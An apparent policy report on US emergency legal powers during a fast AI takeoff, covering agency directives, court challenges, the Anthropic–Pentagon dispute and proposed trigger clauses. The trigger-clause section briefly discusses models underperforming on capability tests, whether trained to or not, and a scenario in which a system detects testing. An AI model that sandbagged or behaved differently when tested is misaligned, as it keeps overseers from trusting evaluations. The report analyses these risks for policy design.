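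The accompanying guidance sets deadlines for each step within the three days. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, agencies should start assessing a flaw within two hours of its addition to the catalogue, preserve evidence and apply critical patches within a day, and finish a report on any break-in by the end of the third day. Agencies must collect the evidence before patching, because restarting a device can erase traces of an intruder. So even an agency that already has the patch may need several hours before it can safely install it.

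CISA required agencies to update their policies immediately and their procedures for common flaws within 60 days, but gave them 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to meet the directive's new deadlines. A three-month takeoff that began on June 10 would have ended before the three-day limit became mandatory. CISA could still have set short deadlines for individual flaws during that time.

Several specialists doubt that agencies can meet the deadlines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, expects frequent three-day deadlines and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

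Wiley also points out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch. These gaps could matter a great deal in a takeoff, because a model far better than people at finding flaws would mostly use ones nobody else knew about. A faster schedule for fixing known flaws would not stop it, so agencies would have to limit the damage in other ways, such as taking systems off the internet.

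### What agencies do after a deadline

The Cisco firewall directive is the best recent evidence on compliance. Seven weeks after its one-day deadline, CISA found that agencies had marked some devices as "patched" when the new software was still vulnerable. The Record's *Federal agencies not fully patching vulnerable Cisco devices amid 'active exploitation'* reported that attackers were exploiting such devices inside federal agencies. The agencies may have believed they had complied. A one-day deadline leaves little time to check that everyone has installed the right version.

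Even correct patching did not always remove attackers. At one unnamed department, attackers had installed malware that let them return in March 2026 without using the original flaws, according to The Record. CISA found the malware while monitoring federal devices and concluded that updating a compromised device "did not necessarily remove an existing threat actor", MeriTalk reported. In late April, almost seven months after the first directive, CISA ordered agencies to check their devices again. They had until April 24 to test the devices and until April 30 to reset them, according to SecurityWeek.

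CISA also had to update the SD-WAN directive on March 11, two weeks after issuing it, adding further actions and requiring agencies to report on the activity logs they had sent in (CISA, 2026).

These cases don't show what share of agencies met the first deadlines. In 2023 CISA reported that agencies fixed flaws in its catalogue nine days faster on average than other flaws, which suggests that a binding deadline helps. But CISA lists the flaws that attackers are using, so agencies might have fixed them sooner even without a deadline.

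Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which CISA officials quoted in their June blog post, covers organisations in general, most of which CISA's directives do not bind. It found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time for a complete fix had risen to 43 days. These figures suggest that if a takeoff made known flaws much easier to exploit, many companies would still be exposed weeks after a patch came out, and CISA could only advise them to hurry. The figures are not compliance rates for federal agencies, and the gap between 43 days and three does not show how often agencies break the rules.

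### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

TSA, best known for checking passengers at airports, also regulates the security of pipelines and railways. Its administrator can issue a *security directive* to private companies without advance notice or public comment if the directive has to take effect immediately to protect transport. The directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials from several departments ratifies it. TSA can renew a ratified directive.

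TSA had held this power since 2001, but for pipeline cybersecurity it relied on voluntary guidelines until criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware. On May 7, 2021, the company shut down a pipeline that carried almost half the fuel used on the East Coast, and drivers across the Southeast lined up for gas. TSA's first pipeline cybersecurity directive took effect three weeks later.

| Event | Date | Days after the attack |
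|---|---|---|
| Colonial shuts down its pipeline | May 7, 2021 | 0 |
| First directive takes effect | May 28, 2021 | 21 |
| Operators' security reviews due | June 27, 2021 | 51 |
| Second directive takes effect | July 26, 2021 | 80 |
| Rewritten second directive takes effect | July 27, 2022 | 446 |
| TSA asks for ideas for a permanent rule | November 30, 2022 | 572 |
| TSA publishes the proposed rule | November 7, 2024 | 1,280 |
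| Comments close | February 5, 2025 | 1,370 |

The first directive required the operators of about 100 critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours and to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator whom officials could reach at any time. It also gave them 30 days to compare their defences with TSA's guidelines and report any gaps. But operators had no new legal duty to strengthen their systems until day 80, when the second directive began requiring specific defences.

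TSA could legally have issued the first directive on the day of the attack, and news coverage of the petrol shortage made the emergency obvious. Officials still took three weeks to decide what to require and draft it, which is too long for a two-week window. An agency that already had a draft could have moved much faster, as CISA does with directives that follow a familiar pattern.

Haste also led to mistakes. Operators complained that the second directive prescribed measures suited to office computers, and that some of these measures could disrupt pipeline control equipment. A year later, TSA replaced many of the detailed instructions with security goals and let operators propose how to meet them. An emergency order to AI developers could easily have the same fault, because officials may know less than the companies about how to secure a large training cluster without breaking it.

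Enforcement was also uneven. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that TSA needed to do more to track operators' compliance with the 2021 directives and follow up on it.

The permanent rule has moved at the ordinary pace of rulemaking. TSA proposed it three and a half years after the attack, and it would cover nearly 300 operators of pipelines, railways, public transport and buses. At the end of 2025 TSA had still not issued a final rule and was keeping the pipeline duties in force by renewing the directives every year.

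The repeated renewals have kept pipelines under binding rules while TSA works on permanent ones, but the public had no formal chance to comment on duties that have lasted for years. That tradeoff is probably worth making in a takeoff, but TSA's power covers only transport. It could order a pipeline company to disconnect an AI agent from its control room, but it could not give orders to the agent's developer if that company was outside the transport sector.

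### Emergency orders for the electricity grid

The energy secretary has two emergency powers over the grid. The older one, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, applies during a war or when a shortage of electricity, a sudden rise in demand or another cause creates an emergency. The secretary can order companies to generate, deliver or exchange power, without notice or a hearing. On February 14, 2021, as a winter storm hit Texas, the state's grid operator asked for such an order and received it the same day.

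An order that may conflict with environmental law can last at most 90 days, but the energy secretary can renew it. On May 23, 2025, eight days before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the Department of Energy ordered it to stay open. It renewed the order in August and November. The time limit forces the secretary to reconsider the order every few months, but it doesn't cap how long an emergency can last.

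Congress added the second power, section 215A, in 2015 to deal with attacks on the grid. The president must first identify in writing a *grid security emergency*, such as a cyberattack that is under way or imminent and could seriously disrupt the electricity supply. The secretary can then order the owners, operators and users of critical grid equipment to take the emergency measures needed to protect or restore it.

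These orders expire after 15 days. The secretary can reissue them if the president finds that the emergency continues. One order would cover a two-week takeoff, but a three-month takeoff would need five renewals. No president had used this power by the end of 2025, so nobody knows how quickly utilities would carry out an order.

An AI-driven attack on the grid would clearly qualify under section 215A if it threatened the power supply. It is less clear whether officials could use either authority to cut off electricity to a data centre where a dangerous model was training. That would be a simple way to stop the training run, but the secretary has to be protecting the electricity supply. If the grid had plenty of power and the real aim was to stop the model, a court would probably see the order as a pretext.

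A real power shortage would give officials a better argument, since utilities already cut off some customers to prevent wider blackouts. A 2025 Texas law requires many large new electricity users, including data centres, to install equipment that lets the utility disconnect them in such an emergency. Even then, the training run might continue on the data centre's own power. Some data centres have backup generators, which the Department of Energy let the Texas grid operator call on under section 202(c) during a storm in January 2026, and some AI companies have built gas-fired plants beside their computers.

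## How emergency measures are blocked or reversed

An American court can suspend an emergency measure the day after an agency publishes it, or leave it in force for a year before ruling that it was illegal. None of the four disputes timed below produced a final ruling within three months. In a takeoff, what happens to a measure would therefore depend mostly on whether a court suspends it early, while the case continues.

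### How a challenge proceeds

Lawsuits during a takeoff would do more to block safeguards than to force the government to adopt them. A plaintiff in federal court needs *standing*, which means a concrete injury that the measure causes and a court can remedy. A developer that had to stop a training run would easily qualify, and so would a cloud company that lost the developer's business. Someone who thinks the government is doing too little would have a much harder time, because courts require an injury more specific than a danger everyone shares, and they rarely order an agency to use a power it has chosen not to use.

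A company that objects to an executive order usually sues the officials who carry it out, because the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't cover the president. The company generally has to obey in the meantime, since filing a lawsuit doesn't by itself suspend the order. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, written when Hegseth threatened to use the act against the company, Rozenshtein (2026) expected Anthropic to comply under protest, because refusing can be a crime, and to ask immediately for a temporary restraining order. Judges sometimes grant these within days. If a judge issues one before hearing from the government, it lasts up to 14 days and the judge can extend it, so a single order could last through a two-week takeoff.

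A *preliminary injunction* bars officials from enforcing a measure until the case ends. Getting one usually takes weeks because both sides submit evidence first. A court can also issue a *stay*, which suspends the measure itself. Before granting either, judges consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that a later victory could not repair, whether blocking the measure would hurt others, and where the public interest lies. When the government is the defendant, judges treat the last two questions as one.

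A developer could show irreparable harm fairly easily, because companies usually can't recover lost profits from the government. The decision would then depend on whether the measure looked lawful and how dangerous the judge thought the model was. The judge might have a few days to assess evidence that AI researchers disagree about. Government lawyers can submit classified evidence for the judge to read in private, but only if officials have already gathered it.

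### Whom a ruling protects

Until 2025, a single district judge could block a federal policy across the country, even for people who had not sued. On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. CASA* that judges probably lack the authority to do this. An injunction can now go only as far as the plaintiffs need.

Plaintiffs can still seek a nationwide ruling in other ways. The justices did not decide whether courts can still strike down an agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), and judges have continued to do so. Plaintiffs can also bring a class action. Thirteen days after the ruling, a New Hampshire judge blocked the birthright citizenship order at issue in *CASA* for a nationwide class of children.

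The change matters little for an order to one named company, which would sue for itself anyway, but it matters more for a general pause. If one developer won an injunction, it could resume training while its competitors still had to wait, which would give them a strong reason to sue right away. This could easily happen with export controls. They are exempt from the usual APA lawsuits, so a developer that won on constitutional grounds would normally free only itself.

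A court that finds a measure illegal can leave it in place while the agency corrects it. Judges consider how serious the errors are and how much disruption striking the measure down would cause. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the main ruling for Anthropic against the Pentagon, cites a case in which another court left a flawed decision standing because overturning it risked regional blackouts. An agency defending an AI rule could make a similar argument, but it would need evidence of what would happen without the rule.

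### Four cases from measure to ruling

The table counts days from the start of each measure. The Anthropic dispute has two rows because the Pentagon relied on two statutes and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

| Measure | Start | Early decision on suspending it | Main ruling | Days to main ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA interim rule on truck engines | January 31, 2012 | Rule stayed in force | June 12, 2012: struck down | 133 |
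| Workplace vaccine-or-test standard | November 5, 2021 | Suspended on day 1, reinstated on day 42 | January 13, 2022: suspended again | 69 |
| Tariffs under IEEPA | February 1, 2025 | Appeals court let them continue on day 117 | February 20, 2026: not authorised | 384 |
| Anthropic designation, California case | February 27, 2026 | Blocked on day 27 | August 27, 2026: illegal | 181 |
| Anthropic designation, Washington case | March 3, 2026 | Suspension refused on day 36 | September 25, 2026: lawful | 206 |

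The Environmental Protection Agency's interim rule let the engine maker Navistar keep selling engines that exceeded a pollution limit if it paid a penalty on each. Its competitors, which had met the limit, sued. According to Justia's *Mack Trucks, Inc., et al. v. EPA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington found that none of the grounds for good cause applied. The court thought the agency was trying "to rescue a lone manufacturer from the folly of its own choices". But the rule had already been in effect for more than four months, and the agency issued a permanent version that September. A government that exempted one AI developer from a pause could expect a similar lawsuit from the others.

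The vaccine-or-test standard would have required large employers to make workers get vaccinated against Covid-19 or take weekly tests. A federal appeals court in New Orleans suspended it the day after OSHA published it. Another appeals court, chosen by lottery to hear the challenges, reinstated it 41 days later. The Supreme Court then suspended it again by 6 votes to 3, holding that OSHA had probably exceeded its authority. OSHA withdrew the standard within two weeks and never enforced the testing requirement.

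On the same day, the Supreme Court let the government enforce a vaccine requirement for health workers. The health department had issued it as an interim final rule, which, like OSHA's standard, took about two months to write and was published on the same date. The challengers argued that the delay showed there was no real emergency, but the court accepted that the department had good cause to skip advance public comment because it had found that acting before winter would save lives.

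President Trump's tariffs lasted much longer. They included a 10% charge on imports from all trading partners and up to 145% on some Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law. A trade court ruled against them on May 28, 2025, but the next day an appeals court let the government keep collecting them. The Supreme Court heard the case on November 5 and decided it on February 20, 2026 (*The IEEPA Tariffs Decision in the US Supreme Court*). It held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Learning Resources, Inc., et al., v. Trump*, 2026). By then the government had collected well over $100 billion. Trump announced a replacement tariff under a different statute on the day of the ruling.

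Three of the six justices in the majority against Trump's tariffs relied on the *major questions doctrine*, which requires officials to have clear permission from Congress to use a power of vast economic or political importance (King, Farah and Clark, 2026, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*). An order to halt all frontier training under the Defense Production Act would face the same objection. Rozenshtein thinks the government's case under that act weakens the further a demand goes beyond buying an existing product ahead of other customers.

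### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Anthropic dispute is the only one of the four about AI, and the government acted very quickly at the start. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designations followed on March 3.

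Anthropic filed both lawsuits on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction 17 days later. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) barred the agencies from enforcing the measures, but she delayed its effect for seven days so that the government could seek an emergency stay. The government appealed on the seventh day without asking for a stay, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

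The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the second statute. In its April 8 order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but considered its financial risk "relatively contained". They gave more weight to the prospect of courts managing how the military obtained vital AI during an active conflict. They did not decide whether the designation was legal, but they sped up the case.

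Anthropic had therefore won in one court and lost in the other within six weeks. Because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, part of its measure stayed in force after the California injunction, and A&O Shearman's *DOW and Anthropic showdown continues* warned contractors that they still had duties under the second statute.

The later rulings also conflicted. In August, Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing and misused the first statute. In September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority thought officials had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights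 Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because since 2018 that court has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive.

The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer in this dispute, and even Lin agreed that it could choose another supplier. An order to stop a training run would instead control what a company did on its own computers, and a court might defer less to the officials who issued it.

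### What the timings mean for each window

An order that takes effect at once would probably stay in force for at least part of a two-week takeoff. Anthropic took ten days to file its lawsuits, and neither court had ruled two weeks after that February announcement. But planners can't count on that much time. In January 2017 a judge in Brooklyn blocked part of Trump's first travel ban a day after the president signed it, and a judge in Seattle suspended most of it nationwide six days later. The companies and states that opposed OSHA's standard had almost two months' warning and could prepare their arguments before seeing the final text. AI developers with large legal teams could do the same if officials spent weeks discussing a pause in public.

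Some emergency measures achieve their purpose before a court can block them. Inspectors who have already read a developer's safety tests will still know what they learned if a court later issues an injunction. A pause, however, works only while it is in force, so a stay on the third day would remove most of its value.

In a three-month takeoff, officials should expect a court to rule on whether to suspend an emergency measure if a developer sues. They could appeal if they lost, but OSHA's standard was suspended for 41 days before a court reinstated it. A developer could make a lot of progress in that time, and reinstating the measure would not undo it. Within a year, a trial or appeals court would probably decide whether the measure was legal, although the Supreme Court might not. The government would also have time to correct its mistakes and issue a new version.

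### The dispute over judicial checks

Supporters of quick review worry most about a government that uses an emergency to punish opponents or to keep power permanently. Lin's ruling gives them a recent example. She found no evidence that the Pentagon had any supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the public dispute, and wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the D.C. Circuit's decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors unsure what could get them excluded.

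The danger would be greater in a takeoff, because a president who took control of the most capable AI systems under an emergency power might become very hard to remove, and officials might be able to safely ignore a court ruling that came a year later. Congress is a weak substitute for the courts. In 2019 it voted twice to end the national emergency that Trump had declared to build a border wall, but he vetoed both resolutions and Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities to override him.

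Sceptics doubt that judges would block emergency measures. Courts have often deferred to the executive on national security, and their rulings can come too late to matter. President Roosevelt authorised the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in February 1942, and the Supreme Court upheld their exclusion almost three years later, in December 1944. Officials can also avoid review by never issuing a formal order. Rozenshtein observed that Hegseth did not need to win in court if threatening Anthropic was enough to change the company's behaviour. The NSA's private requests to AI companies are also hard to challenge, because a company that agrees has no order to contest.

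Others think judges should defer to the executive in an emergency. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that the executive has better information than judges at such times and can act faster. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government, applied a similar view to AI in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer agreed with Lin that national security should not end judicial review, but thought the ruling gave too little weight to the military's uncertainty about a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

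The four cases suggest that judges can act quickly but may not do so reliably. Two of the measures were blocked within a month, but the tariffs continued for more than a year, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about Anthropic. Quick court review seems most useful against a public order that punishes one company on weak evidence. It offers much less protection against secret pressure or a measure tied to military operations.

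A quick ruling can also do harm if the danger is real. Wrongly suspending a measure could allow the release of a model that nobody can recall, although a judge who wrongly refuses to suspend it could leave the government with powers that nobody can take back. A judge can also suspend only part of a measure, for example by keeping the reporting and inspection duties in force, letting a pause run for seven days and requiring the government to produce its evidence by then. That would be a better response to an uncertain warning than waiting months for a full trial, but it would work only if officials had written the measure so that its parts could operate separately.

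### Writing a measure that survives

Courts are more likely to let an agency skip public comment if it supports its claim of an emergency with specific findings rather than general claims about danger. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2016) describes several cases in which agencies had skipped this step. Courts upheld aviation security rules issued after the September 11 attacks and air tour safety rules issued after seven helicopter accidents in a year. But the D.C. Circuit rejected an interim rule on gas pipelines because the energy regulator offered no evidence beyond its own expertise for its prediction that companies would rush to build before a permanent rule arrived.

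An AI agency might make almost the same prediction about developers rushing to start training runs. It would need more concrete evidence, such as a company's schedule, a reservation of computing time or a test result. Officials could subpoena some of these records before writing the rule.

Governments should also assemble the evidence before announcing a decision, because a decision is harder to defend if the reasons are gathered afterward. In the Anthropic case, the Pentagon's four-page justification came after Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures. Officials prepared it one business day after Hegseth's instruction, and he issued the designation two business days later. Lin inferred that they had written it to support a decision already made. She also noted that the government's explanation had changed during the lawsuit, and that the day after the designation became final, a senior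 official had told Anthropic they were "very close" to a new contract.

A narrow measure is usually more likely to survive a court challenge. The designation that survived in Washington applied only to work for the Pentagon, which helped the judges describe the harm to Anthropic as contained. Hegseth's broader ban also covered contractors' unrelated business, and Lin found no statute that authorised it. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude instead (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). An order is easier to defend against this argument if it explains why milder steps would fail.

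The Supreme Court's vaccine ruling is also a reason to keep emergency rules narrow. The justices objected to a standard that covered 84 million workers in almost every industry, but had no doubt that OSHA could regulate researchers who worked with the virus. Rules for a few laboratories training the most powerful models would resemble regulation of those researchers more closely than a limit on everyone who uses a large computer would.

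Officials should give the company a chance to respond, even if only a day or two. Lin ruled that Anthropic had a right to a hearing before the government acted, because officials had shown no urgent reason to skip one. In a true emergency, a hearing afterwards may be enough, but the order should explain what would happen if the government waited to hold one first.

An expiry date can also help, though less than the other choices. Courts have sometimes accepted that an agency had to act immediately but asked why the rule could not be temporary. A 14-day pause addresses that concern and reduces the harm to the company. But an expiry date can't give an agency authority it lacks. The Supreme Court suspended OSHA's standard even though it would have expired after six months.

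Inviting comments after an interim rule takes effect also lets the agency fall back on *Little Sisters of the Poor*, the 2020 ruling that suggested such an invitation might be enough even without good cause. Justice Clarence Thomas dismissed the question of good cause in a footnote. Squillace finds it surprising that no other justice's opinion mentioned the point, and this makes it hard to know how firmly the court would stand by it.

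That case also took years to resolve, which is another reason not to rely on it. It concerned two interim rules that let employers with religious or moral objections leave contraception out of their health plans. The agencies issued the rules in October 2017, a judge blocked them nationwide that December, and the Supreme Court ruled in the government's favour in July 2020. An agency that made the same argument for an AI rule might eventually win, but the rule could be blocked for the whole takeoff. The agency would be safer if it wrote down its evidence for good cause on the first day and also invited comments.

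## Preparing legal powers before they are needed

A government could do much of the slow work of a legal response before a takeoff begins. Lawyers can draft orders, legislators can debate who should hold each power, and agencies can hire people who understand the models. Several research groups have published detailed proposals for such preparation since 2024. Governments have adopted some of the milder ones, mainly reporting duties, but the United States has no statute that clearly lets an official halt a dangerous training run.

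### The argument for acting early

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and build up their ability to regulate it well later. They start from four assumptions:

- AI could plausibly cause a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years.
- Nobody can say with much confidence what such systems will do, what risks they will bring or how best to manage them.
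- A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions to oversee it takes years, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

The case for acting now depends mostly on the assumption that preparation takes a long time. If a government could get ready in a few weeks, it could wait for better evidence. Winter and Bullock expect preparation to take years because a government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and draft powers that are both flexible and lawful.

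The evidence for preparing in advance is stronger for staff than for legal authority. Parliament gave ministers power over the Scunthorpe furnaces in a day, but the evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office had only 36 staff two years after the AI Act became law. A legislature might be able to pass a short emergency statute during a takeoff, but the government might have nobody who could judge which training run to stop.

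Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited money and political effort on preparation. They think a measure would be worth taking even if it had a 95% chance of being wasted. This is convincing for money, since a testing agency is cheap compared with the stakes, but less so for political effort, because Congress passes few laws and each attempt takes time that might have gone to another.

They recommend duties to report to the government and to publish safety policies, followed by independent audits. They would also protect whistleblowers, fund a permanent federal testing centre, improve security at AI companies and create a "reserve corps" of outside experts officials could call in during an emergency. They leave out wider emergency powers because they worry about how a government might use them.

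### Plans for an emergency

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, makes more practical proposals. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it in November 2025. The paper points out that 180 days passed between President Trump's first order on AI in January 2025 and the action plan that the order commissioned. The length of software tasks that AI could complete nearly tripled in that time.

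American AI companies were sharing information with the federal government voluntarily, and Egan and colleagues expected them to share less as the disadvantages of openness grew. They therefore want the White House science office to prepare a plan for making information sharing and safety testing compulsory if the voluntary system fails. Officials would work out which existing statutes they could use and which powers they would have to ask Congress for. Under compulsory testing, a developer could not release a model with dangerous capabilities until it had shown that its safeguards were adequate.

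A plan like this needs regular checking. The main powers of the Defense Production Act, one of the strongest tools they identified, had already lapsed when they wrote. The government's national plan for responding to cyberattacks, first published in 2016, went eight years without a substantial revision.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical emergency that closely resembles a fast takeoff. A company's newest model makes its AI research ten times faster. The safety team asks for a pause, the company's leaders refuse, and within days or months the system far surpasses the best human scientists. The paper recommends that the government halt development, secure the model's weights and bring experts together within 48 hours of detecting the danger. Officials could easily spend that time looking for a law that allows the halt.

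They would also have to agree that the moment had come. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, found that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over AI should set off an emergency response. Some laws now mention the danger, including California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). But *AI Security Policy*, from the nonprofit The Future Society, notes that no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

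The table compares some of the proposals with the nearest measures in place by December 2026.

| Proposal | Nearest measure so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Laws in California, New York and the EU | A federal duty; New York's duties begin only in January 2027 |
| Inspectors inside AI companies | METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic | Government inspectors with a legal right to enter |
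| Government testing before release | Voluntary access under the June 2026 order | A duty to take part |
| A group to coordinate agencies | The "Super Intelligence Force" | Any new power over companies |

### Standing powers that fit the danger

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used a standing power to restrict foreign nationals' access to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did so in response to Amazon researchers finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

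Officials removed a powerful model from public use without a new law. But they used an export power to deal with a faulty safeguard, and they cut off American customers whom the restriction did not cover. Like other export controls, the order would also have done little to stop research by the company's American staff.

The AI Kill Switch Act would create a shutdown power designed for AI. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the grounds for a shutdown order would include a loss of control, as well as unintended behaviour by a model that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Conditions like these are easy to verify and hard to abuse. But the damage condition can be met only after the damage has happened, and officials might not learn of a loss of control inside a laboratory in time to act.

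The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. A model that a company kept for its own research would earn nothing directly, so the revenue test could also exempt the model driving a takeoff. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu has confirmed that the bill would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

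One of the bill's best features is that companies would have to keep a working kill switch even before any emergency, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. Otherwise, a company might receive a lawful order to stop and have no tested way to obey it.

### A trigger clause, worked through

A trigger clause can take effect even if officials hesitate, unlike a standing power, which an official must decide to use. Winter and Bullock recommend conditional rules of this kind to keep regulation flexible. Trigger clauses may also be easier to pass than immediate restrictions, since legislators who doubt that a takeoff will happen can expect the clauses never to apply.

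Suppose Congress passed the following clause, invented here as an example.

The government keeps a secret collection of AI research projects that each took skilled people about four working weeks. The condition is met when any model, released or not, completes half of them without human help. If METR's current trend continues, public models would reach tasks of that length in about nine months, and companies' internal models would probably do so sooner.

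Each leading developer must run the test every month, under conditions that keep the projects secret, and report a pass within 24 hours. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, then has 14 days to repeat the test, and its director certifies the result. If a developer refuses access, the director can rely on other evidence.

The developer's own report alone triggers weekly progress reports and government inspections. After certification, the developer must also meet strict security rules, and the Commerce Secretary may pause a training run for 14 days. The Secretary must identify a specific danger in writing and give the developer two days to respond.

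**When it expires.** The power to pause ends after 90 days and the reporting duties end after 180, unless Congress votes to extend them.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The model passes the developer's test |
| 1 | The developer reports the pass; weekly reports and inspections begin |
| 15 | CAISI's director certifies the result; security rules apply |
| 17 | Earliest possible pause |
| 31 | A pause that began on day 17 ends |
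| 105 | The power to pause expires |
| 181 | The reporting duties expire |

Officials would get information almost at once, but a pause would come too late for a two-week takeoff. With monthly tests, the model might also have crossed the threshold up to a month before day 0. Congress could allow a three-day pause based on the developer's report alone, though this would stop some harmless projects. It makes sense to let light duties begin on weak evidence and to require a person to decide on the more burdensome ones.

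A developer could dispute the result by arguing that the projects were unlike real research or that its staff had helped the model. It might also argue that Congress can't make a law's application depend on a test result. That argument is weaker, because in 1892 the Supreme Court upheld a similar law, which required the president to suspend duty-free imports from a country if he found that country's tariffs unreasonable. The developer would have a better case if Congress had let an agency choose the condition, since the court has recently become stricter about Congress leaving such choices to agencies.

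Evasion is a more serious problem. A developer could keep a token human role in every project so that its model never officially worked alone. It could divide the research among several models that each failed the test, or train a model to do badly on it. A model might also do badly without anyone at the company intending it. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, the system can detect when it is being tested, and its developers fear they can no longer trust the results.

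Congress could make the clause harder to evade by adding a second condition that would trigger it by itself, such as a doubling in the developer's overall rate of progress, which METR has tried to measure at Anthropic. But each extra condition would also cause more false alarms. Employees would probably notice most attempts to evade the clause, so it would work much better if they could safely report them.

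### Drafting in advance

Britain passed its Coronavirus Act in six days partly because officials had a pandemic bill ready. The sponsors of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) seem to have had a draft ready too. The bill's posted text is time-stamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

Another available text is a draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball, which defines a developer's "safety and security framework", including its criteria for pausing training (Ball). Definitions like this are some of the hardest parts of an AI bill to write in a hurry.

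US presidents have prepared emergency orders in secret since the 1950s. *Presidential emergency action documents* are orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that a president can sign as soon as a particular crisis happens. The Eisenhower administration wrote the first ones for a nuclear attack. There were 56 in 2017, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for more oversight of these documents. Early versions would have allowed the president to detain "dangerous persons", censor the news and suspend the right to challenge imprisonment in court.

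None of the documents has leaked, and no president is known to have used one. Outsiders know about them mostly from related records. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President’s Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) draws on about 500 pages of such records, from a review that the George W. Bush administration began in 2004. At least one document concerned a wartime power to shut down or take over "wire communication" facilities, and the administration apparently added three more about that power. A president might try to use it to disconnect a data centre, but would first have to proclaim a war or the threat of one.

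*What are PEADs and why they aren't scary*, published by the Mississippi Law Journal, defends the documents as sensible planning for predictable emergencies. Planning is sensible, but it doesn't require this much secrecy. The Brennan Center found no evidence that the Bush administration had shown the documents to Congress. A secret draft also saves only the time needed to write it, because legislators, judges and companies would still see it for the first time during the crisis, when they would be least willing to take its limits on trust.

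A useful set of drafts on AI would include a demand under the Defense Production Act for information from each leading developer, an export-control letter covering model weights, and a priority-rated order for computing time. Lawyers could leave blanks for the company's name and the evidence. The president could share the drafts with congressional committees and keep only the sensitive details classified.

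### Getting the warning sooner

These drafts would help little if officials learned of the takeoff too late. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies report incidents within 24 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. It also defines an incident more broadly than California does. Developers would first have to make a case that their system did not threaten national security, and any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident. A surprising test result could require a report even if nobody had been hurt.

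The definition matters as much as the deadline. The EU's code of practice treats some cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the code isn't binding, and a narrow reading of the AI Act itself might leave them out, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. (LawAI is another name for the Institute for Law & AI, where Bullock works.)

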